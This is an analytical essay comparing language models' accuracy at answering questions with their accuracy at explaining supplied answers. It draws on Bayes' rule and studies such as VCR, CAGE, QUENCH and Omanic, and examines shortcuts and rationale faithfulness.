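# Do language models explain a known answer better than they find their own?

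## Answering a question and explaining a given answer: the two tasks

A language model is a computer program that estimates, from the text so far, how probable each possible next fragment of text is, and writes by choosing one fragment after another. Researchers can give it a question and ask for an answer, or give it both the question and the answer and ask why that answer is right. They have set models both tasks since about 2018, partly to train them and partly to find out how they reason. Models have often looked better at explaining than at answering.

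*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from an idea in cognitive science that people tend to find it easier to explain why a given answer is right than to find the answer themselves, because a learner who knows the answer only has to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. Whether the same explanation applies to language models is hard to settle, and much of the difficulty comes from the nature of the two tasks.

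*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used dataset of some 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks which team the most valuable player (MVP) of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The question does not name the player, so a reader has to find out that the MVP was Buddy Hield, and then that Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings. Each of these steps is a "hop", and a question that requires combining two or more facts is a multi-hop question. Hield is the intermediate entity, the person, place or thing that links the steps. Yang and colleagues call this the bridge entity.

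The "gold" answer, Sacramento Kings, and the gold entity, Hield, come from the dataset's annotation, and the experimenters treat them as correct. Hield has since left Sacramento, so a model that correctly named his present team would still be wrong according to the dataset. "Predicted" answers and entities are those the model produces itself. For example, it may predict that another player was the MVP and then predict that player's team.

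In the question-only condition, the model gets the question and must find the answer. In the answer-given condition, it gets the question and the answer, "Sacramento Kings", and must produce or choose a rationale, which is the written steps or facts offered as the reason the answer is correct. A good rationale here would be that Hield was the MVP and plays for the Kings.

A model may write out reasoning in the question-only condition too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the name "chain of thought" for a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final answer. They chose the name partly because explanations typically come after an answer, and these steps come before it. The order affected accuracy in their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When models wrote the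 reasoning after the answer, they were about as accurate as when they wrote none.

Experimenters give a model the answer in several ways. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, ended one prompt with "commonsense says" and the other with the answer followed by "because". They called the setting without the answer "reasoning" and the setting with it "rationalization". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, marked the right option of a multiple-choice question with the word "CORRECT" and also used the term rationalization. Here the term means writing reasons for an answer that is already fixed, and doesn't imply dishonesty.

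The answer given to the model need not be the gold answer. Rajani and colleagues trained their model to explain gold answers and then had it explain predicted ones, some of which were wrong. In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked a model for a rationale for every option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones.

Some notation keeps these apart. Write q for the question, a for the answer and r for the rationale. P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a when it sees only the question. P(r|q) is the probability that it comes up with rationale r from the question alone, and P(r|q,a) is the probability that it comes up with r once it has the answer too. If the model reasons first and answers afterwards, the first two are connected:

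P(a|q) = sum over all r of P(r|q) × P(a|q,r)

In words, the model reaches an answer as often as all the routes to it add up to.

### What the answer is worth to an ideal reasoner

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new information, gives the remaining quantity:

P(r|q,a) = P(r|q) × P(a|q,r) / P(a|q)

Knowing the answer makes a rationale more probable if it leads to that answer more often than rationales do on average. The more often it does, the larger the increase. This effect alone is enough to produce a large gap between answering a question and explaining a given answer.

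Suppose a model has three candidates for the MVP. It assigns probability 0.5 to a wrong player, 0.3 to Hield and 0.2 to another wrong player. It then has to recall the player's team. If it chose Hield, it answers "Sacramento Kings" with probability 0.8. If it chose either wrong player, it gives that answer with probability 0.02, since two players seldom share a team. Its chance of giving the gold answer is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.254, or about 25%.

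Once the model is given the answer, it should put about 94% on Hield, because Hield's route accounts for 0.24 of that 0.254. The answer is the only new information about basketball it has received, and its logic was already flawless.

If the question instead asked in which country the MVP's team plays, the gold answer would be "United States", which is true of nearly every professional player the model might name. In this hypothetical case, the three candidates lead to that answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5.

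| Candidate for MVP | Probability from the question alone | Leads to "Sacramento Kings" | Probability given that answer | Leads to "United States" | Probability given that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong player | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4% | 0.50 | 42% |
| Buddy Hield | 0.30 | 0.80 | 94% | 0.80 | 41% |
| Another wrong player | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.50 | 17% |

The model now gives the gold answer 59% of the time because many wrong lines of reasoning also lead to it. Knowing the answer therefore does little to identify the right reasoning, and the leading wrong option remains slightly more likely than Hield.

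This model's explanations are far more accurate than its answers on the team question (94% against 25%) but less accurate on the country question (41% against 59%). The model is the same ideal reasoner in both cases, so a gap in either direction does not by itself prove a defect.

Lin and colleagues prove the general version. A rationale's "utility" is the probability that it leads to the gold answer, and μ is the average utility of the rationales a model writes from the question alone. When the model also conditions on the answer, the average rises to μ + Var/μ, where Var is the variance of the utilities. The average rises from 0.25 to 0.76 in the team question and from 0.59 to 0.62 in the country question. If every rationale had the same utility, the variance would be zero and conditioning on the answer would not raise the average.

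The theorem is sound, but "utility" here means only reaching the gold answer, and a rationale can do that without being true. A rationale that merely asserts that the MVP plays for the Sacramento Kings leads to the gold answer with near certainty, so Bayes' rule multiplies its probability almost fourfold, compared with about threefold for the correct rationale about Hield. The problem also arises in practice, where Lin and colleagues had to tell their model not to simply restate the answer. Rajani and colleagues, who collected explanations from people shown the right answer, had to discard those that said only that the answer was correct.

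If quality means more than the chance of reaching the right answer, an extra condition is needed to guarantee that knowing the answer does not lower average quality. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, score a rationale by its chance of reaching the right answer multiplied by a term that favours brevity. Their proof that knowing the answer does not lower the average score assumes that this score and the chance of reaching the answer are not negatively correlated. The same algebra applies to any measure of quality, such as truth or clarity. The change in average quality equals the covariance between quality and the chance of reaching the answer, divided by the average of that chance, μ. If false rationales are more likely than true ones to reach an answer, supplying that answer therefore makes a larger share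 of the rationales false.

A real model is also not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the way a model writes, from left to right. To draw rationales with the probabilities P(r|q,a), the model would have to account, at every word, for how all the possible continuations bear on the answer at the end, and there are far too many to add up. Putting the answer in the prompt is a workaround, and nothing forces the result to match the formula. Models fail at much simpler sampling tasks. The same paper shows one that strongly favours some numbers over others when prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, with all numbers equally likely. Because sampling rationales directly is so hard, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) keeps one stored rationale for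 each question and answer and revises it by repeated random updates. The 94% is therefore a benchmark for an ideal reasoner. A prompted model could fall short of it, and could also do better than its own question-only performance would suggest.

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Lin and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had answered incorrectly in all eight attempts. They gave it the answers and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5, used as a strict judge, rated the reasoning for more than half of the questions as coherent and free of any sign that Qwen3-1.7B had seen the answer.

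The experiment shows that a small model can often write acceptable reasoning towards an answer it does not find in eight tries. It does not measure how much better the model explains than it answers. The rise from none to more than half compares answers that match the gold answer with rationales that a judge approved. The experimenters also chose the questions because the model failed on them, which fixed the low score in advance, and they prompted the model to write as though it were discovering the solution, without hinting at the answer.

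The two tasks are hard to compare partly because a question usually has one right answer but many acceptable rationales. Different good lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made use of this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took the most common final answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A lenient judge who accepts every good rationale gives a model more ways to succeed at explaining than at answering, while a strict comparison with one reference rationale marks down good rationales that differ from the annotator's.

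Li, Wang and colleagues show in *MEQA* that such scores can differ widely. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer multi-hop questions about news events and to explain its answers in free prose. By one measure, 91% of the steps in its explanations contradicted neither the question nor earlier steps. By another, which counts how many steps match the gold explanation, the same explanations scored about 22 out of 100. Li and colleagues attribute much of the high score to brevity, since a short explanation that repeats part of the question contains little that could be contradictory.

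Chance levels differ as well. A model that guesses among five answers is right 20% of the time, and one that guesses which of two rationales is better is right 50% of the time. Suppose a model scores 50% on the five answers and 60% on the two rationales. It has covered 38% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the answers but only 20% on the rationales, even though its raw score on the rationales is higher. When the model has to write its rationale from scratch, there is no obvious chance level to subtract.

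A rationale can meet one standard of quality and fail another. Suppose the model, given "Sacramento Kings", writes that Buddy Hield won the MVP award while playing for Sacramento. Many readers would find this plausible, and it would pass a simple match with the reference because it names the gold entity. But it is false, since the Diamond Head Classic is a college tournament and the Kings are a professional team. Checking a rationale for plausibility, a match with the reference or truth also doesn't show what happened inside the model.

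Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria in use and sorted them into four: whether a step is true to the information provided, whether it follows from earlier steps, whether the earlier steps supply everything it needs, and whether it helps to reach the right answer. Meeting the last criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that reached the right answer on grade-school problems and found that only two had done so by coincidence. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding that up to 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, came from invalid reasoning. A recent scoring scheme, *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), has a judge give each chain of thought separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, so that whether it is true is at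 least scored separately from whether it is useful.

Faithfulness is the most difficult of these criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers use the term to mean that a text agrees with its source. In the narrower sense that matters here, a rationale is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale is to people. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparison with gold labels does not help either, since the labels reflect what people think the model should have done. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that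 these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which changes a step in the chain of thought that ought to matter and checks whether the final answer changes too. The test doesn't apply in the answer-given condition, because the experimenter supplied the answer and the model's reasoning didn't lead to it. A rationale for that answer can be true or false, convincing or weak, but hardly faithful in this sense. This test therefore can't be used to compare how faithful models are in the two conditions.

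The cleanest way to avoid most of these problems is to score the same thing in both conditions. In the basketball example, that means measuring how often the model names Hield as the player when it has only the question, and how often when it also has the answer. The ideal reasoner's rate rises from 30% to 94% on the team question and from 30% to 41% on the country question. The two rates in each comparison have the same target and the same chance level. Few experiments score the same thing in both conditions, though one design comes close by testing both tasks with both gold and predicted intermediate entities.

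### Three readings of the gap

If a model does better when given the answer, and the scoring is fair, the simplest explanation is that the answer supplies useful information and the model uses it, as any competent reasoner would. In that case, the gain should be large for specific answers, such as a team, and small for common ones, such as a country. Researchers should also be able to use the question-only condition to estimate how often the model picks each player and how often each player leads to the gold answer. Those estimates should roughly predict how often the model names Hield once it knows the answer.

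Another reading is that models find explaining easier even after accounting for the information in the answer. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, through intermediate concepts. A model that already has the output can work from both ends. The words "Sacramento Kings" might help it recall Hield when the description of a tournament would not. If so, the model should name the right player more often than Bayes' rule would predict from its question-only performance, and it should keep some advantage even when the answer narrows the possibilities very little. This claim concerns how models retrieve what they know, and it could be true alongside the claim about information.

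The explanations may only look like reasoning. Models have been trained on a vast number of explanations and can produce text in that style for almost any conclusion. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, not that it has identified where a decision came from. If this explains the gap, explanations should score high when judges reward plausibility and lower when they check facts.

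The best check is to ask a model to explain a wrong answer. The PINTO system relies on the assumption that a model will find accurate supporting knowledge only for the correct option, since true facts that support a false answer should be hard to find. If this holds, the quality of a rationale helps indicate whether the answer is right. But if a model can argue just as well for a wrong answer, such as that the MVP plays for the Chicago Bulls, then a good explanation of the correct answer is weak evidence that the model could have reached it by reasoning.

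## The first direct comparisons, in 2018 and 2019

Two early experiments had models both explain a known answer and find their own, then compared the results. The models were small and are now long outdated, and researchers had to train them on thousands of examples of each task. Supplying the answer made a large difference in the experiment where models chose a rationale from a list, but almost none in the one where a model wrote its own.

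### Choosing a rationale for a film scene

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, built Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a dataset of about 290,000 questions on 110,000 still images from films. Software outlined and numbered the people and objects in each image. Crowd workers then wrote a question about the scene, an answer and a rationale, using tags such as "[person1]" to refer to people.

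In one scene, person1 points a gun at person2, and the question is why. The correct answer is that person1 and person3 are robbing a bank and person2 is the manager. The wrong options are that person1 wants to kill person2, is upset with person2, or is protecting a daughter. The correct rationale is that there seems to be a bank vault in the background and person3 is waiting beside it for someone to open it. One of the three wrong rationales is that robbers sometimes hold a gun in the air to get attention.

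Models choose one of four answers, given the image and the question. In a separate test, they are also given the correct answer, even for questions they got wrong, and choose one of four rationales. The first test is a question-only condition and the second is an answer-given condition. Guessing scores 25% on each. A third score is the percentage of questions for which a model gets both the answer and the rationale right, and guessing scores about 6.2% on it.

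Zellers and colleagues reused each correct answer as a wrong option for three other questions, and did the same with the rationales. They did this instead of asking people to write wrong options, because people tend to write wrong answers in a recognizable style. A program picked options that looked relevant to the new question but differed in meaning from its correct option. Each answer is right once and wrong three times, so its style does not reveal whether it is correct. When BERT, a 2018 Google language model that scores text but does not write it, read only the options, it chose the correct answer 27.7% of the time and the correct rationale 26.2% of the time.

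Text-only BERT received the question and the options but not the image. R2C is Zellers and colleagues' model, which uses both BERT and the image, and MLB is an older model for answering questions about images. The main results on the test set, in percent, were as follows.

| | Answer | Rationale, given the gold answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| MLB | 46.2 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
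| BERT, text only | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

BERT scored 10.6 points higher on rationales than on answers. R2C's gap was only 2.2 points, mostly because it did much better than BERT on answers.

The two tests have the same number of options, which makes their scores easier to compare than most. But Zellers and colleagues set the difficulty of each test by hand. Their program had a setting for how strongly to avoid wrong options that resembled the correct one. They had workers try samples at several settings and, for each test, chose one at which people scored roughly 90%. People's scores on the two tests are therefore nearly equal partly by design. BERT scored higher on rationales than on answers when people found the two about equally easy, and other settings would have produced a different gap between its scores.

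MLB and three other older models for questions about images did worse on rationales than on answers, by 7 to 19 points. These models used GloVe, an older way of representing words that gives each word the same set of numbers in every sentence. When Zellers and colleagues replaced BERT with GloVe in R2C, its validation scores fell to 46.4% on answers and 38.3% on rationales. The rationales average 16 words and the answers fewer than 8, so a model that reads long sentences badly would be hurt more on rationales. Supplying the gold answer could make rationales the easier task only if the model read well enough to use it.

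### Two nearly independent scores

If getting the answer right had no bearing on getting the rationale right, the "both" score would be the product of the other two scores. For BERT, that product is 53.9% × 64.5% = 34.8%, and the observed score was 35.0%. For R2C, the product is 43.8%, and the observed score was 44.0%. BERT chose the right rationale 64.9% of the time when it chose the right answer (35.0 / 53.9) and 64.0% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

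The near-independence is surprising if both tests measure understanding of the scene. A confusing image should make both harder, and a model that has identified a robbery should also be more likely to identify why the vault matters. The result suggests that BERT used different clues in the two tests, and that at least one set had little to do with what was happening in the scene.

This near-independence does not prove that the models lack understanding, for two reasons. First, Zellers and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each test, so no single model answered a question and then justified its answer. Second, people's scores also look almost independent. The product of their two scores is 84.6% and their observed score for both parts is 85.0%, a difference of less than one question on the 200-question human test. The human figures are a weak check, though, because different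 groups of workers did the two halves, and people made so few errors that their "both" score had to fall between 84% and 91%. Still, the near-independence means that a model's score on rationales is very little evidence of whether it had good reasons for its own answers.

In one example, R2C correctly predicted that person2 was about to remark on how cute person4's children were, but it chose a rationale about a crib in the room when there was no crib. The correct rationale was that person4 seemed to be showing person2 a photo.

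The pattern persisted in stronger models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, tested several models that had first been trained on large collections of captioned images. The models chose the right rationale about three quarters of the time, whether or not they had chosen the right answer. The best of them, VILLA, scored 75.4% on answers, 78.7% on rationales and 59.5% on both, close to the 59.3% expected if the two were independent. It scored 3.3 points higher on rationales than on answers, a gap much closer to R2C's than to BERT's. VILLA dates from 2020, so its scores don't reflect current models either.

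Li and colleagues also trained single models to do both tasks, and these models scored slightly higher. They attributed the gain to twice as much training data, and concluded that answering and justifying were not different kinds of task for the models.

### The word-overlap shortcut

The main objection to the rationale scores is that a correct rationale tends to share words with the question and answer, so a model can find it by matching words. Someone explaining why person1 and person3 are robbing a bank, for example, will probably mention person3 and a bank. The wrong rationales come from other scenes. The program changed their tags to people in the new scene but chose some of those people at random, so a wrong rationale may well mention someone who has nothing to do with the question.

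Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that in 67.8% of the answer questions and 65.2% of the rationale questions, the correct option shared the most tags with the text the model was given. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, report scores of 66.15% on answers and 63.04% on rationales for a rule that always picks the option with the most overlap. The rule needs no training and ignores the image, yet it does slightly better than R2C on answers and nearly as well as text-only BERT on rationales.

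The shortcut was therefore at least as useful for answers as for rationales, so its existence alone cannot explain why BERT did better on rationales. BERT may have used it more for rationales. It scored 64.5% on rationales, about the same as the rule, but its 53.9% on answers was far below what the rule would have scored. These results would fit a model that had learned to match words for rationales but not for answers, although BERT could have reached its rationale score by a different method.

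Other experiments suggest that models did depend more on text when choosing rationales. When Li and colleagues removed the image in their 2023 tests, VILLA lost 14.9 points on answers but only 7.7 on rationales. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) removed the question but kept the correct answer. R2C's score on rationales barely moved, from 67.2% to 66.3%, and two other models also lost less than a point. The paper also measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. In the three models, the median share of attention on the answer rather than the question ranged from 72% to 86%, although answers make up only a little more than half of the words.

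The result shows that these models relied heavily on the supplied answer, but a person could often manage without the question too. Answers in VCR are usually full sentences, so someone who hears that two people are robbing a bank can pick out the supporting evidence without knowing the question.

Ye and Kovashka went further by replacing the tags in correct options with pronouns such as "he" and putting the tag from the question into the wrong options. These changes mostly preserved the options' meaning. On about 16,000 questions about a single person, four models lost an average of about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales. Three of the four still did better on rationales than on answers, so matching tags did not fully explain the lead.

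In a harsher test, they hid one word in each option, using another model to choose the word whose loss would do the most damage. Scores dropped by 14 to 32 points on answers and by 18 to 34 on rationales, and all four models now did worse on rationales than on answers. One would expect the opposite, since rationales are about twice as long and losing one word should matter less. About a quarter of the hidden words were person tags, and many others were words like "he" and "is" that carry little meaning. The test exaggerates how fragile the models were in normal use, because it used the correct labels to choose which words to hide. Still, a model that had understood the whole rationale should not have lost so many points when one word was hidden.

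Models also did badly when Li and colleagues (2022) replaced verbs and nouns with synonyms. R2C's score fell from 63.8% to 52.8% on answers and from 67.2% to 54.7% on rationales. The paraphrasing tool probably caused some of that drop through errors such as turning "about to start singing" into "around to begin singing".

Reusing correct answers as wrong options also left some other clues in place. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the answer options alone, with no question or image, and it scored 51.84%, far above BERT's 27.7%, probably because their model could compare the options. The program had picked wrong options that were unlike the correct one, and these were more like each other, so the correct answer was often the one least like the rest.

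Researchers have tried to remove these shortcuts by changing the training or the data. Ye and Kovashka hid 30% of the words in the options at the start of training and gradually reduced the share, so that a model could not depend on any one word. This raised one model's score on rationales from 68.5% to 70.6% on the ordinary questions and from 34.7% to 47.9% on those with a damaging word hidden. Li and colleagues (2022) tried to connect the two tasks. They added a third, in which the model gets the correct rationale and chooses the answer, and trained the model so that its predictions and internal representations agreed across the tasks. All five models they tried improved.

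Wang and colleagues built new test questions, using ChatGPT to write wrong options that shared more words with the question. They also edited objects out of the images. In the hardest version, the correct answer had the most overlap with the question in 43.9% of cases, down from 66.3%. The answer accuracy of VL-BERT, another model that combines text and images, fell only from 75.5% to 70.5%, and extra training on similar data raised it to 73.7%. If VL-BERT had relied on overlap alone, its accuracy would have fallen by far more than five points.

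Some researchers still use VCR. *MMCOMET* (2026), which supplies models with a large collection of commonsense facts, says that baseline models typically choose rationales by their most noticeable features. This claim is based on six sample questions, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

### Writing a rationale: CAGE

Rajani and colleagues built a system called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE), in which OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, wrote rationales for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is where people put the food for a really long hike, and the options are a recycling center, a house and a backpack.

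The reasoning and rationalization settings differ in order. In reasoning, or "explain-then-predict", GPT wrote an explanation from the question and the options, and BERT then read all three and chose an answer. In rationalization, or "predict-then-explain", the answer comes first. Only an explanation that comes before the answer can change it, for better or worse. Chain-of-thought prompting is a later form of explain-then-predict in which the same model does both steps.

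On the original version of CommonsenseQA, which has three options per question, explaining first raised BERT's accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. But on a harder version with five options, BERT scored 55.7% with the explanations and 56.7% without them. In some cases the explanation contained the right answer and BERT did not use it.

Rajani and colleagues contrast their gains with an earlier experiment by Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues on e-SNLI, a dataset in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another. In that experiment, accuracy dropped by less than a point when the model predicted first and then explained, and by about two points more when it explained first and based its answer only on the explanation. Neither order was reliably better in those years.

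Rajani and colleagues first judged the explanations by comparing them with ones that people had written. The explanations GPT wrote without the answer scored only 4.1 on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. A model without the special training scored 0.8. Their other automatic measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of the human explanations. GPT's perplexity was 32, meaning that it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 32 equally likely words.

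They also showed people an explanation without the question and asked them to guess the answer. People's guesses matched the model's answer 42% of the time, whether GPT had written the explanation before or after the answer. With explanations written by people, the figure was 52%. Random guessing among three options would give 33%, so none of these explanations made the answer obvious.

The two kinds of explanation were equally informative, and Rajani and colleagues found that they were also "often identical" or differed only in word order or in which of the options they mentioned. For the hiking question, GPT wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" without the answer and "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies" with it. The researchers thought the explanations written with the answer seemed only slightly better.

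GPT may not have used the supplied answer at all, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language models. If it didn't, its "rationalizations" were comments on the question that would have been much the same for any answer, rather than explanations of the answer it was given.

The experiment's design made the supplied answer of little use to GPT. The prompt listed all three options in both conditions, so the supplied answer only identified which one to explain. In VCR's rationale test, by contrast, the gold answer was a whole sentence that the model would not otherwise have seen. GPT also learned both tasks from the same human explanations, written by people who had seen the right answer. As a result, it was trained to write like someone who knew the answer even when the prompt didn't supply it.

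The answer may have had some effect, since a few pairs of explanations differed by swapping one option for another. The guessing test could easily have missed such changes, because people can guess equally well from two sets of explanations with different content. A better test would give GPT each of the three options in turn as the answer and check whether the explanation changed to match. The closest test Rajani and colleagues report is of BERT. When they rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, BERT's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, so the content of the explanations at least affected its answers.

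### Why choosing and writing give different results

Choosing a rationale is easier to score than writing one. Zellers and colleagues made VCR multiple-choice because automatic measures often scored incorrect machine-written text higher than correct human-written text. CAGE's low BLEU score may likewise reflect only that its explanations were worded differently from the crowd workers'.

But a model that chooses well may not be able to explain anything. It only has to rank one good rationale above three that came from other scenes, and someone else has already noticed the vault. Having a model write its own rationale exposes failures that a list of options would hide. One CommonsenseQA question asks what feeling people get from knitting. When GPT wasn't given the answer, it wrote that "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", which is false but points to the right option. When it was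 given the answer, "relaxation", it repeated the question, writing "you can do knitting to get the feeling of what?" More recent tests of written rationales use far stronger models and check whether the rationales are true.

CAGE has one advantage over VCR as a comparison, which is that GPT wrote the same kind of text with and without the answer. The difference between the two conditions is therefore a fairly direct measure of what the answer added. VCR's main results include no score for choosing a rationale from the image and question alone. BERT's 10.6-point lead is the difference between its scores on two different tasks, so some of it may have nothing to do with having the answer.

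## Two-hop questions with the correct or the predicted intermediate entity

VCR and CAGE tested what happens when a model has the final answer. In a two-hop question, experimenters can also supply the intermediate entity. A model that gets the basketball question wrong may not know that Buddy Hield was the MVP, or it may know that but not his team. Telling the model that the MVP was Hield shows which fact it was missing.

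Doing this for both answering and explaining gives four conditions.

| | The model finds the entity itself | The experimenter supplies the gold entity |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | It works out who the MVP was, then names a team | It learns that the MVP was Hield, then names his team |
| Answer to rationale | It learns that the answer is the Sacramento Kings, works out who the MVP was and writes the rationale | It learns about both Hield and the Kings and writes the facts that connect them |

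No published study appears to cover all four conditions with the same models, questions and scoring, so the evidence has to come from separate studies, most of which are about answering questions.

### What each pattern of results would mean

Suppose a model finds the gold entity with probability p. From the gold entity it reaches the right answer with probability s, and from a wrong entity it reaches the right answer with probability c. Its accuracy is then:

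- with its own entity: p × s + (1 − p) × c
- with the gold entity: s

Supplying the gold entity therefore raises accuracy by (1 − p) × (s − c). In the earlier Bayes example, p is 0.3, s is 0.8 and c is 0.02, so accuracy on the team question would rise from 25% to 80%. For a question about the team's country, c is 0.5, so accuracy would rise only from 59% to 80%, even though the model is just as bad at finding the MVP.

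If answer accuracy jumps when the model is given the correct intermediate entity, the model was failing to find the entity rather than to use it. If accuracy stays low even then, the model is failing at the second hop. If accuracy was already high without the entity being given, either the model usually finds the correct one or wrong entities also lead to the right answer. Checking which entity the model named would distinguish these two cases.

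When the model explains a known answer, though, it can also work back from the answer to the intermediate entity. If it does this well, telling it about Hield should improve its answers much more than its rationales. If the rationales improve just as much, the model was making poor use of the answer. If the rationales stay poor even when the model has both Hield and the Kings, that suggests it can't recall the connecting facts or can't write them down properly. Rationales should be scored on whether those facts are right, with no credit for naming Hield when the experimenter has supplied him.

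All of this assumes that a model uses a supplied entity as it would use its own, but it may not. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models change their final answers when experimenters correct or alter an intermediate structure. The models often wrote structures that agreed with their answers, but did not reliably revise the answers after an edit. The strongest models did best on a task where a rubric directly determines the grade, but even there a gap of roughly 6 to 13 percentage points remained. Low accuracy with a gold entity could therefore mean that the model ignored the entity. Experimenters can reduce this risk by writing the entity into the question, as in "Which team does Buddy Hield play for?", so that the model doesn't have to choose between its own entity and the supplied one.

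### Quiz questions with gold and predicted answers

*QUENCH* (Khan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to the full design. It uses 400 quiz questions, collected mostly from YouTube videos, in which the letters X, Y and Z replace the names to guess. Seven models first named the hidden entities. Each then wrote one rationale for its own answers and another for the gold names. A jury of three language models marked each name right or wrong and scored each rationale from 1 to 5, and Khan and colleagues converted the results to a scale of 100.

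| | Names the entity | Rationale for its own entity | Rationale for the gold entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86 | 90.4 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 80.0 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 58.6 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 36 | 54.8 | 87.6 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that models are much better at reasoning between a question and its correct answer than at explaining their own predictions. The scores for gold entities are high, and the weakest models gained most, but the columns are not directly comparable. If a mark of 1 out of 5 counts as 20 out of 100, a model that wrote only worthless rationales would still score 20. Rescaling the rationale scores to start at zero lowers Gemma's 54.8 to 43.5 and GPT-4-Turbo's 90.4 to 88. Across the seven models, the lead of own-entity rationales over names shrinks from 4–19 points to 0–8.

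The gain from gold entities could also come entirely from replacing wrong entities with correct ones. The jury compared every rationale with the reference rationale, which explains the gold entity, so a model that named the wrong singer and explained that choice well would still lose marks. If each model explained its correct guesses exactly as well as it explained gold entities, the published averages would imply scores of about 36 for Gemma's rationales for wrong entities and 46 for GPT-4-Turbo's, or roughly two marks out of five. Those are plausible marks for a rationale about the wrong entity, so the models may be no worse at explaining their own answers than at explaining gold ones.

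The study also leaves out the condition that matters most for two-hop questions, answering with a gold intermediate entity. In most of its questions the hidden name is the final answer, so the experiment compares gold with predicted answers, not gold with predicted intermediate entities. A few questions do link one hidden name to another. One hides the Chinese epic *Journey to the West* as X, its character Sun Wukong as Y and the manga hero Son Goku as Z, and says that Z shares his name with Y. The study could have tested the missing condition by supplying Sun Wukong and asking for Z, but the models had to name all three. The appendix also prints the naming prompt where the prompt for gold rationales should be, so it is unclear how the models received the gold names.

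### Answering each step from the gold earlier answers

Newer benchmarks include a gold answer for every step of a question, so researchers can directly test how well a model answers when given the gold intermediate entities. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 967 four-step questions, which trained students checked and corrected. To answer one of them, a model must identify who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country (Ireland), how many three-member committees a group of seven can form (35), and which Irish party was founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

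In the step-by-step test, each sub-question contains the gold answers it needs, as in "What is the country of citizenship of Bernard Shaw?" The final sub-question has the same answer and the same four options as the whole question, so scores on the two have the same chance level. The table gives both scores in percent for three models that newer ones have since replaced.

| | Whole question, no written reasoning | Final step from gold answers, no written reasoning | Whole question, chain of thought | Final step from gold answers, chain of thought |
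|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 78.4 |

Correct intermediate answers raised scores by 13 to 21 points when the models answered immediately, but by only 6 to 9 points when the models wrote out their reasoning. With a chain of thought, the models mostly found the intermediate answers themselves. About 20 points of their shortfall remained even when every intermediate answer was correct.

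Gu and colleagues attribute the weak final step to difficulty combining several facts. That doesn't fit the step-by-step scores well, because the final sub-question already contains the earlier answers. The question "In Ireland, which political party was founded 35 years before 1968?" is harder in itself than the question of who wrote *Candida*.

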